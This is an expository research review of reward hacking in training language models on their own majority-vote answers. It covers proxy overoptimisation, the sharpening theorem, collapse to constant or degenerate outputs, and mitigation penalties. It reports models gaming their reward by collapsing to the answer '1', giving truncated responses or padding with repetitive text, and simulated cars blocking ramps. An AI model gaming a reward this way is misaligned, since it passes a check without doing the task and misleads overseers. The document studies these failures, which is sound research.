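The causal variant depends on whether someone chooses among existing cases or changes them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers are both longer and better. The paper predicts that optimising for length would then produce longer answers of no higher quality. That seems right if a model learns to pad its answers. But someone who picks the longest of several ordinary answers will tend to pick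 an informative one.

Similarly, ranking finished models by consistency does not change them, so the ranking can remain informative about correctness if developers never trained the models for consistency. Once developers expect such rankings, they have a reason to train for the score, and evaluators can no longer assume that models differ little in their shortcuts.

### How accuracy can rise and then fall

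*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often optimising a proxy helps at first but does harm later. The researchers used small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and optimised agents for proxy rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell below an earlier peak as optimisation pressure increased. That percentage is weak evidence about consistency, since the researchers generated the rewards at random, but their explanation is more general.

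Suppose training can raise a model's ability, *a*, and its shortcut, *b*, from zero, but limited capacity means that 2*a* + *b* cannot exceed 3. Consistency is *a* + *b*. The most direct way to raise it is to increase both equally until each reaches 1, which uses up the capacity. After that, consistency can rise only if ability falls to make room for more of the shortcut. Consistency is highest when *a* is 0 and *b* is 3. It therefore rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3, while accuracy rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

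Karwowski and colleagues describe rewards as directions in space and an agent's possible behaviours as a region with flat sides. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the proxy raises both at first. When training reaches a side of the region, it has to turn and follow that side, which may reduce the true reward. Each later turn carries the same risk, which is lower if the angle between the two rewards is small.

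### A correlation that held before training

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the correlation to define reward hacking. The base policy is the system's behaviour before optimisation. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

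One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. When the researchers optimised for speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the ramps onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars on the ramps could not move. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the original correlation gave no information about what would happen if a car did.

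In the sharpening illustration, the proxy is whether an answer matches the favourite, and the true reward is whether it is right. Their correlation before training is about 0.20. After full sharpening, every answer matches the favourite, so the proxy no longer varies and there is no correlation to measure. But accuracy has risen from 52% to 60%, so this is not reward hacking under the definition. The model that always says "yes" is, because its accuracy is below 52%. The definition therefore covers a fall in accuracy but not the loss of a useful signal.

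Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They measure the distance by the chi-squared divergence, which for a single question is the average of

(new probability of the answer) / (old probability of the answer) − 1

over the answers the trained model gives. If the favourite's probability rises from 0.6 to 1, the divergence is 0.67. If an answer that once had a probability of 0.01 becomes the only answer, it is 99. The standard penalty in language-model training, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses the logarithm of the same ratio. It gives 0.51 and 4.6 in these two cases, so it penalises the constant answer much less heavily relative to ordinary sharpening.

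They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × divergence)) / *r*

In the illustration, this guarantees that full sharpening raises accuracy by at least four percentage points. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by considering the worst true reward that still has a correlation of *r* with the proxy. Their bound is eight points, exactly the gain in the illustration.

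Both guarantees treat the proxy as a fixed rule, but a majority-vote reward changes as the model changes. If the reward were tied to the starting model's most common answers, a model that gave the same answer to every question would be penalised wherever the starting model's most common answer was different. If training keeps recalculating the majority, that model can get the full reward. The guarantees therefore apply to sharpening only while the most common answers stay the same.

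The chi-squared penalty worked well in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. In the traffic simulator, the true reward was −2,280 for the base policy, −57,380 after optimisation without a penalty, and −1,150 with the chi-squared penalty. They also trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The true reward was 16.4 before optimisation, 9.2 without a penalty, 16.8 with the standard penalty and 16.9 with the chi-squared penalty. However, these results use the best strength of each penalty, which they needed the true reward to identify. Liu and colleagues object that a developer could not do this in practice.

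### How much pressure is safe

Optimising for consistency can still be useful despite these results. In the illustrations, accuracy rises when an evaluator picks the best of a few models, when training makes a model give its favourite answers more often and those answers are mostly right, and when the model still has spare capacity. In four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never fell from a peak. Manheim and Garrabrant note that moderate interventions can be more effective than extreme ones.

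It is hard to know when to stop training. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Under this rule, training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below the sine of that angle times the gain per unit in the proxy's own direction.

In the capacity example, the angle is 45 degrees. Consistency rises by 1.41 per unit of distance until the model runs out of capacity, and by 0.45 afterwards. The rule stops training when this rate falls below 1, so training stops exactly where accuracy is highest. If the developer had assumed an angle of at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.37, and training would have continued until the model had lost all its gains in ability.

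The rule prevented the true reward from falling in all the experiments. However, it often stopped while that reward was still rising, because it has to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the assumed angle. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

Laidlaw and colleagues set the strength of the penalty according to the correlation *r*, with a weaker correlation requiring a stronger penalty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers can only estimate *r* and have no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a simulation of insulin treatment.

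With a majority-vote reward, the outcome depends heavily on the starting model. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) treats collapse as a joint effect of training on many problems, because changes on one problem affect others. In its simulations, collapse set in at a sharp threshold, and models that were confident at the start never collapsed, even with much longer training. But a confident model's favoured answers can still be wrong, so avoiding collapse is not enough to make training beneficial. Predictions made before training ranked runs by their risk of collapse but were poorly calibrated, so a developer could use them to compare two runs but not to estimate how risky either was.

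The angle, the correlation and the share of favourites that are right all describe how consistency relates to the truth, so a developer cannot calculate them from consistency scores alone. To estimate them, she needs some questions with known answers, and she has to assume the same relation holds for the questions she cannot check.

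## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on their own majority answers, mostly with mathematics questions. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy. At first, accuracy usually rises about as fast as when a model trains on the true answers. On large sets of questions, it tends to fall later, sometimes to almost zero.

### How majority-vote training works

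Two groups proposed the method at about the same time. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call it test-time reinforcement learning, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call it self-rewarded training. Both repeat the same four steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each question in a small batch.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one for each question.
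3. Each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the rewarded answers more probable.

Suppose a model answers a question 32 times. It answers "12" 14 times, "15" nine times, and gives nine other answers once each. If each answer earns 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 14/32, or about 0.44. Common training algorithms compare each reward with this average, so the 14 matching answers score 0.56 above it and the other 18 score 0.44 below it. If the right answer is "15", the update makes the nine right answers less probable. If all 32 answers agree, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on the model.

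The update changes the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning that led to the final answer. It also affects the model's answers to other questions, because the same parameters produce all of them.

Shafayat and colleagues note that earlier methods also trained models on majority answers, but usually for only one or a few rounds. The newer methods take a fresh vote at every step, so the majority answers, and the rewards based on them, can get better or worse as the model does.

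Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. They used 64 samples for each vote and 32 of these for the update. Shafayat and colleagues mostly trained on one set of questions and tested on others. Each of their training steps used 16 questions, with 32 samples per question.

### Early gains

The table shows the percentage accuracy of six models before and after test-time training. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, AIME 2024 is a much harder competition with 30 problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

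| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 to 73.0 | 7.7 to 15.8 | 24.9 to 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 to 83.4 | 12.9 to 40.2 | 29.1 to 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 to 80.5 | 7.9 to 23.3 | 31.8 to 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8 to 83.2 | 7.9 to 24.0 | 33.2 to 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 to 63.7 | 4.6 to 10.0 | 30.8 to 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3 to 89.3 | 26.9 to 46.7 | 48.1 to 53.0 |

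Zuo and colleagues emphasise a relative gain of 211% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. That set has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about eight more correct answers. The 37-point gain on MATH-500 is better evidence because the set is far larger. When they trained the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers for comparison, its accuracy followed almost the same curve.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can also raise its accuracy on questions it did not train on. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of questions, its accuracy rose on the others too. Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on about 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and, separately, on 919 older AIME problems. In both cases, its accuracy on newer competitions roughly doubled and was about as high as after training on true answers.

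Part of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored lower on MATH-500 than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right but 36% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged about 2,340 tokens, and the software cut off any response at 3,072 tokens. After training, its responses to these problems averaged about 620 tokens, and the model got 71% of them right.

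A model that runs out of space before it states an answer gets no reward from either method, so both would train it to be brief. This may help explain why their early results are so similar. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a study of such internal rewards cited by He and colleagues, also attributes the early gains to learning the right output format.

However, format is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B was already extensively trained in reasoning and scored 90% on MATH-500. Test-time training added only one point there, but it raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52% to 69%, a gain of about five problems.

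### The sharpening theorem

As He and colleagues showed, a fully optimised round of majority-vote training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. The size of the factor follows from what the training maximises:

average reward − *β* × (distance from the model before the round)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer before the round and *q* its probability afterwards. The average reward is simply *q*, because only majority answers earn anything. The cheapest way to increase *q* is to scale all the other answers down by the same factor, so the quantity to maximise is

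*q* − *β* × [ *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ]

Increasing *q* slightly raises the reward by the same amount. It raises the penalty by *β* times the logarithm of (new odds / old odds), where the odds are *q*/(1 − *q*) and *p*/(1 − *p*). The two effects balance when this logarithm equals 1/*β*, so

new odds = old odds × *e*^(1/*β*)

With *β* = 1, each round multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The table shows the probabilities over four rounds if the majority answer starts at 0.40, the runner-up starts at 0.35, and many other answers share the remaining 0.25.

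| Rounds | Majority answer | Runner-up | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The calculation never uses the true answer. The model's accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 97% if the majority answer is right, and falls from 35% to 2% if the runner-up is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also illustrates the second case, with a popular false answer whose share of the votes grows each round.

 

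That paper (2026) traces the problem to rewarding a consensus that nothing outside the model has verified.

The theorem by He and colleagues applies this result repeatedly, assuming the majority answer never changes. Once that answer's probability is close to 1, each fully optimised round divides the other answers' total probability by about *e*^(1/*β*). Lines of reasoning that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model in the theorem becomes more certain without reasoning any better.

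The theorem describes the direction of training better than its speed. Shafayat et al. set the penalty weight *β* to 0.001, which gives a factor of *e*^1000, so a single fully optimised round would put almost all the probability on the majority answer. He et al. used no penalty in their main runs. In practice, each round makes only one small update, whose size limits the speed of training.

To check the theorem, they trained a model on one question at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. On one question, the majority answer's share rose from 13% at the first step to 39% at the tenth, 91% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. Three other questions gave similar results, and the majority answer did not change on any of them.

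Ordinary training uses far fewer samples, which makes it less safe to assume that the majority answer stays fixed. In the table's example, the runner-up would get more votes than the leader about 36% of the time with 8 samples, but only about 3% of the time with 1,024. Training with 8 samples would therefore often reward the runner-up, which could overtake the leader before the model settles on either answer.

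The gains also show that majority answers change. If every question kept its original majority answer, accuracy could rise no higher than the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. He and colleagues report that a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of questions, while the trained model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5B version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. They label these results AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.

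Whichever competition it was, the trained 7B model must have moved from a wrong majority answer to a right one on at least 17% of the questions. Sharpening the answers to each question separately can't do this. Training on some questions must have improved the answers to others, whether by teaching the model to reason better or to finish its answers. He and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the training genuinely improves the model, which is hard to reconcile with their general claim that such methods amplify existing preferences and add no new knowledge.

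The theorem also gives no way to tell in advance whether the majority answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal account of when majority answers are reliable.

### Collapse on large sets of questions

Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on the test competitions first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. A full pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps at 16 questions each, so the decline began before the model had trained on every question once and can't have come from memorising answers to repeated questions.

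At the time of the collapse, the rate of agreement and the distance from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few incoherent tokens followed by a final answer of 1. One question asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. Before training, the model had started to work through the problem, whose answer is 8. Afterwards, its entire response was the word "espionage", a dash and the number 1.

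A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, but so does one that always answers correctly, or one that gives each question its own consistent wrong answer. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training leads the model to the constant answer when that is easier to learn than the mathematics. This would explain why the model collapsed sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems, where accuracy collapsed only when training continued beyond two passes.

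The sharpening theorem assumes that the model's majority answer to each question stays the same, so it does not predict this kind of collapse. A model that ends up answering 1 to everything has changed its majority answer on nearly every question. Both the largest gains and the worst failures depend on such changes.

He et al. found a similar rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, with 64 questions per step and 8 samples per question. On three test sets, majority-vote training at first matched or slightly beat training on true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model's uncertainty about its next token also fell faster than under training on true answers.

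They then varied the training settings to see whether better choices would prevent the collapse.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | At 0.6 or 0.8, training became unstable early. At 1.2, it stayed stable longer but reached a lower peak. |
| Updates per batch of answers | With 64 small updates on each batch, the model collapsed within 20 steps. One update per batch was the most stable. |
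| Samples per question | With 32, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted a full pass. |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | A *β* of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. |

When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions. They conclude that the collapse may be a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. Their evidence is good for this model and this range of settings, but their test of the penalty was weak. With *β* at 0.005, the theorem's factor is *e*^200, so the penalty hardly restrains the model. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse, though it would probably have reduced the gains.

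Using more samples leads to a faster collapse, which is surprising because a larger vote identifies the most probable answer more reliably. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote also strengthens the push towards that answer. But the theorem does not explain the faster collapse, because the factor *e*^(1/*β*) does not depend on the number of samples.

In one extreme test, the researchers took a single vote on each of 1,024 questions, then updated the model 1,024 times towards those fixed answers. Agreement with the fixed answers reached 100%, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. So collapse can happen even without fresh votes. However, nearly all the updates used answers from an outdated version of the model, which is known to make training unstable, so the result may be weak evidence about normal training.

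### Rewarding confidence

A developer can also reward a model for being confident in a single answer. He et al. compared majority voting with four such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each separately. All of them tend to concentrate the model's probabilities, but they failed in three ways.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | A final answer that matches most of the samples | Slow decline |
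| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform, on average | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Little spread in the next-token probabilities, on average | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens in the response | Repetitive text |

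The probability reward favours short responses because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response gets a reward of about 0.35 and a 100-token response gets about 0.00003. The model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning.

Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but creates an incentive to add predictable text. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, which gives an average log-probability of −0.105. If the model adds 300 tokens of repetitive text that it predicts with a probability of 0.99 each, the average rises to −0.034, so the reward improves even though the answer is the same.

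Majority voting avoids both problems because it uses only the final answer. Self-certainty was the least sensitive to the training settings but produced smaller improvements.

He et al. say that all these methods sharpen the model's original preferences, but they prove it only for majority voting. For the probability and entropy rewards, they sketch an argument that more probable responses earn higher rewards, which makes them more probable still. The argument does not cover self-certainty, which can give an improbable response a high reward. For self-certainty, the claim rests on experiments, which suggest that it sharpens the model too.

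Other researchers have changed how the vote works. EMPO, a method described by He and colleagues, rewards each answer by the share of samples with the same meaning, so an answer whose meaning appears in 60% of the samples earns 0.6. Another method, Co-Reward, also takes a vote on a reworded version of the question and rewards answers that match either majority. Both methods broaden the kind of agreement that earns a reward, but a model that always gave the same answer would still earn the maximum.

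### Larger models and other subjects

The largest model in these three studies is Qwen2.5-32B, which is small by current standards. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models usually reached higher accuracy after training, and they argue this is because larger models produce better majority answers. But they trained on small test sets, where collapse is less common.

Larger models were no less prone to collapse on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, which also collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on the MATH problems and had mixed results on the older AIME problems. In a study by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters lasted about 40 steps longer than a similar one with 8 billion. They suggest that larger models can exploit a flawed reward more quickly. This remains a guess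 because it rests on only two such comparisons, and it does not tell us how a model a hundred times larger would behave.

A model's earlier training seems to matter more than its size. He et al. tracked the share of answers for which the majority-vote reward matched the reward based on the true answer. This share falls to zero if a model gives the same wrong answer every time. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was close to zero by step 200. For a model of the same size that had already learned from worked examples of reasoning, it stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version that had learned from example answers failed later.

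Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose the time of collapse as a low-compute test of which models are worth training. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where the share just described drops below 1%, and calculating that share requires the true answers. A sudden jump in agreement, like the one Shafayat and colleagues observed, might work instead, but He and colleagues did not test this.

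Most of the models come from the Qwen family, whose results may not be typical. He and colleagues mention concerns that the training data of some models may have included test questions. A model that has partly memorised an answer could recover it through voting, which would make the method look better than it is on new problems. The method also works in other families: Llama 3.1 8B gained 15 points on MATH-500, and two Mistral models gained 5 and 10. The four Qwen2.5 models gained more, 20 to 40 points, but the Llama and Mistral models had already been trained to follow instructions and so had less to gain from learning to finish an answer.

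Mathematics also suits this method unusually well. Most problems have short final answers that software can compare, and wrong answers can be spread over many different numbers. Many other tasks, as He and colleagues note, have no clear rule for deciding which answers match, so the answers can't be put to a vote.

GPQA offers a limited test outside mathematics. Its questions have four options, so wrong answers coincide more easily and guessing scores 25%. Across the six models, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, far less than on MATH-500. The two models specialised in mathematics started close to guessing, and their accuracy barely changed. Their majority answers were probably wrong on most questions, in which case voting could teach them little science. Qwen3-8B, which started with the highest accuracy, gained the most.

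## When wrong majority answers take hold and when they cancel out

Training a model on its own majority answers corrects some of the wrong ones, although a majority vote only returns the answer the model already gives most often. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were among the training questions. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of the 66 and had become wrong on only 3 of the other 68.

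Chance explains some of the 13 corrections. When the researchers split the trained model's samples into two halves, 7% of the majority answers that were wrong in one half were right in the other. But the 13 corrections amount to 20%, almost three times that rate.

The number of questions used in each update seems to matter a great deal. If a model trains on only one question, a wrong majority answer usually gets stronger, and it loses its lead mainly through luck in the early votes. In a large batch, the other questions can outweigh the wrong answer's effect on the update.

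### Training on one question

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH-500, one problem at a time, for 100 rounds of eight samples each. They rewarded confidence (trajectory-level entropy) instead of agreement, so the response with the highest reward could differ from both the majority answer and the model's top answer, which is the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

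In 22 of the 25 runs, the top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, the top answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the two runs where it became right, the response with the highest reward was usually right even while the top answer was still wrong, so the reward favoured the better answer.

Majority votes can also reward the runner-up by chance when two answers are close. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens.

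Suppose a model gives two possible answers to a question with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, and three samples are put to a vote. The more likely answer wins two votes to one 39% of the time, and the less likely answer does so 36% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, all three samples agree and the update changes nothing. A few chance wins can therefore put the less likely answer ahead, and it then wins more votes than the other. Once one answer has a probability of 0.80, it wins split votes four times as often as the other, which is then unlikely to overtake it.

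Their formula compares the starting gap with the noise that builds up before one answer is safely ahead:

chance that the runner-up wins ≈ 1 − Φ( *g* / (*σ*√*η*) )

Here *g* is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's probability to the runner-up's, *η* is the effective size of each training step, and *σ* is a constant for the noise in the votes. Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*, so the formula gives the upper tail of a normal distribution. With two answers and three samples per vote, *σ* is 2/3, and the table shows the formula's values for two step sizes.

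| Starting probabilities | Runner-up wins, *η* = 0.02 | Runner-up wins, *η* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 34% | 42% |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 2% | 17% |

A lower learning rate favours the answer that leads at the start, because more votes take place before either answer gets far ahead, and the noise in those votes averages out. This helps only if the leading answer is right, since it also makes a wrong answer with a small lead more likely to win.

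In a simulated example with ten options, two close leaders and eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the runs, as the formula predicts. In 90% of the runs, the lead last changed long before a typical run reached lock-in. Hwang and colleagues define lock-in in their experiments as one answer reaching a probability of 95%. The sharpening theorem does not cover these early lead changes because it assumes that the majority answer never changes.

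### Predicting the winner before training

The formula treats each answer as having its own parameters. In a real model, an update that makes option C less probable may also lower option B, if both depend on many of the same parameters. Near a tie between B and D, the trailing options steadily lose votes, and this also lowers whichever leader shares more parameters with them. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover and account for it by adding a correction to the starting gap. The correction can be large enough to make the runner-up the likely winner from the start.

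They tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, using 500 questions for each of three models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Before training, they measured how an update to each option's score would move the other scores. They used these measurements to simulate each training run 2,000 times and recorded the predictions. Then they trained the models, usually on one question at a time, until one option reached 95%.

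On runs whose outcome was in real doubt, the predictions that the starting leader would win had Brier scores between 0.117 and 0.159. For comparison, the researchers fitted a standard statistical model to the outcomes, using the starting gap, the largest probability and the spread of the probabilities. Their own predictions were not fitted to the outcomes but still scored better by 0.057 to 0.084. The simple formula without spillover did badly, needing a step size 12 to 40 times the true one to match the results.

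These are strong results for predictions made in advance, but they cover only single-letter answers. When a model reasons at length before answering, many different responses lead to the same answer, and Hwang and colleagues leave that case open. The predicted probabilities were also too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the largest.

The researchers also trained groups of up to 64 questions together. In groups of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% when the same questions had no influence on one another. Training on other questions therefore overturned many leading answers, but not necessarily in favour of correct ones, because a question that settles on an answer early keeps pushing the others towards the same letter, whether or not it is right for them.

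### Right answers that disappear

Hwang and colleagues continued some runs for 300 steps and found that none of the 1,792 locked-in answers changed afterwards. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics problems with longer answers. They followed each problem through majority-vote training and looked at those on which the model ended up less accurate or stayed wrong throughout.

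For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the right answer at first won about 58% of the votes on these problems, but almost none by the last third of training. 41% of samples were right while the majority answers were still changing often, compared with only 3% once they had stopped changing. Some decline was certain because the researchers selected problems that ended badly, so the timing is more informative. Right answers remained competitive for about the first third of training on MATH-500, and for less time on the harder AIME problems. Problems that lost accuracy rarely recovered.

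Across the three models, Lin and colleagues count 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as learned. On MATH-500, these proportions vary considerably between models.

| Model | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The comparison makes training look worse than it is, because "learned" covers only problems that the model could not solve at all beforehand. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.4 to 1, the problem does not count as learned. This helps explain how the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 could rise from 43.9% to 52.1% while more than half of the problems got worse. Suppose the right answer's probability falls from 0.2 to zero on 54 of 100 problems and rises from 0.5 to 1 on 40 others. Average accuracy then rises by about nine points.

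The losses still matter because a reward for correct answers has nothing to reinforce if the model never gives the right answer, whereas a model that gives it one time in five can learn from the reward. Lin and colleagues point out that average accuracy hides this loss.

### How a batch outweighs one question

In ordinary training, each question in a batch produces a gradient, which is a proposed change to the model's parameters, and the update adds these gradients together. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a model's responses to a question came from that question's own gradient.

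| Questions in the batch | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.8% | 3.4% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 3.4% | 0.9% | 25.7% |
| 64 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 128 | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |

With 64 or more questions in the batch, the question's own share of the measured change is below 1%. This figure understates its influence, because the measure grows with the square of the step. In a test, a step ten times as long increased the measured change about a hundredfold. After taking square roots, shares of 0.1% to 0.8% correspond to a movement about 3% to 9% as large as the one the whole batch produces. The rest of the batch still has much more influence, but the effect of a question's own answer is not negligible.

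A more direct test gave a similar result. In the first training batch of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers examined the 76 questions with a wrong majority answer. For each one, they measured how closely the batch's update matched the update that training on the true answer would have produced. The other questions in the batch contributed 0.075 to this match, and the question's own gradient contributed 0.007. To a first approximation, the update made right answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions.

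The question's own contribution was slightly positive even though its majority answer was wrong, perhaps because the model learns to finish its answers even when it trains on a wrong one.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wrong votes in a batch may still add up to a harmful change. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the update that the true answers would have produced from the same responses. They write the first as

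majority-vote update = (1 − *γ*) × ground-truth update + sideways part

The shrinkage, *γ*, is the fraction of the ground-truth update that is missing from the update based on votes. The sideways part is at right angles to the ground-truth update, and the misdirection, *R*, is its length divided by the length of the ground-truth update. Shrinkage only slows training, much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes what the model learns.

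The cosine of the angle between the two updates is (1 − *γ*)/√((1 − *γ*)² + *R*²). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, *γ* was 0.02 and *R* was 0.24, which gives a cosine of 0.97 and an angle of about 14 degrees.

Misdirection depends on whether the errors on different questions point the same way. A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions typically end about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction end a hundred steps away. If the true gradients have a direction in common and the errors do not, the true signal grows faster than the errors as the batch gets larger. Wilson and colleagues derive

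*R*² = *w* × *k*² × (1 + (*wB* − 1)*ρ*ₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*ₜ)

where *B* is the number of questions, *w* is the share with a wrong majority answer, and *k* is the typical size of an error relative to a true gradient. The average alignment between pairs of questions is *ρ*ₑ for the errors and *ρ*ₜ for the true gradients, with 0 meaning that they have no common direction. The table shows the misdirection when 30% of the majority answers are wrong, *k* is 1 and *ρ*ₜ is 0.02.

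| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (*ρ*ₑ = 0) | Shared errors (*ρ*ₑ = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

Larger batches almost remove the effect of unrelated errors, even though the votes are wrong just as often. But shared errors leave a misdirection of about 0.6 however large the batch is.

### Measuring the two updates

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues computed the majority-vote and ground-truth updates for five models before training. They split the questions into halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the ground-truth update from the other. Any two finite batches give different updates, even with true answers, so they also compared the ground-truth updates from the two halves as a benchmark. The last column gives the estimated cosine for a very large batch, after correcting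 for the noise from sampling questions.

| Model | Ground truth with ground truth | Majority vote with ground truth | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

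A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the values above 1 come from sampling error. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For the Llama models, the intervals still allow an angle of about 20 degrees. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors on different questions were no more aligned than the gradients from a random reward, while the true gradients were clearly aligned.
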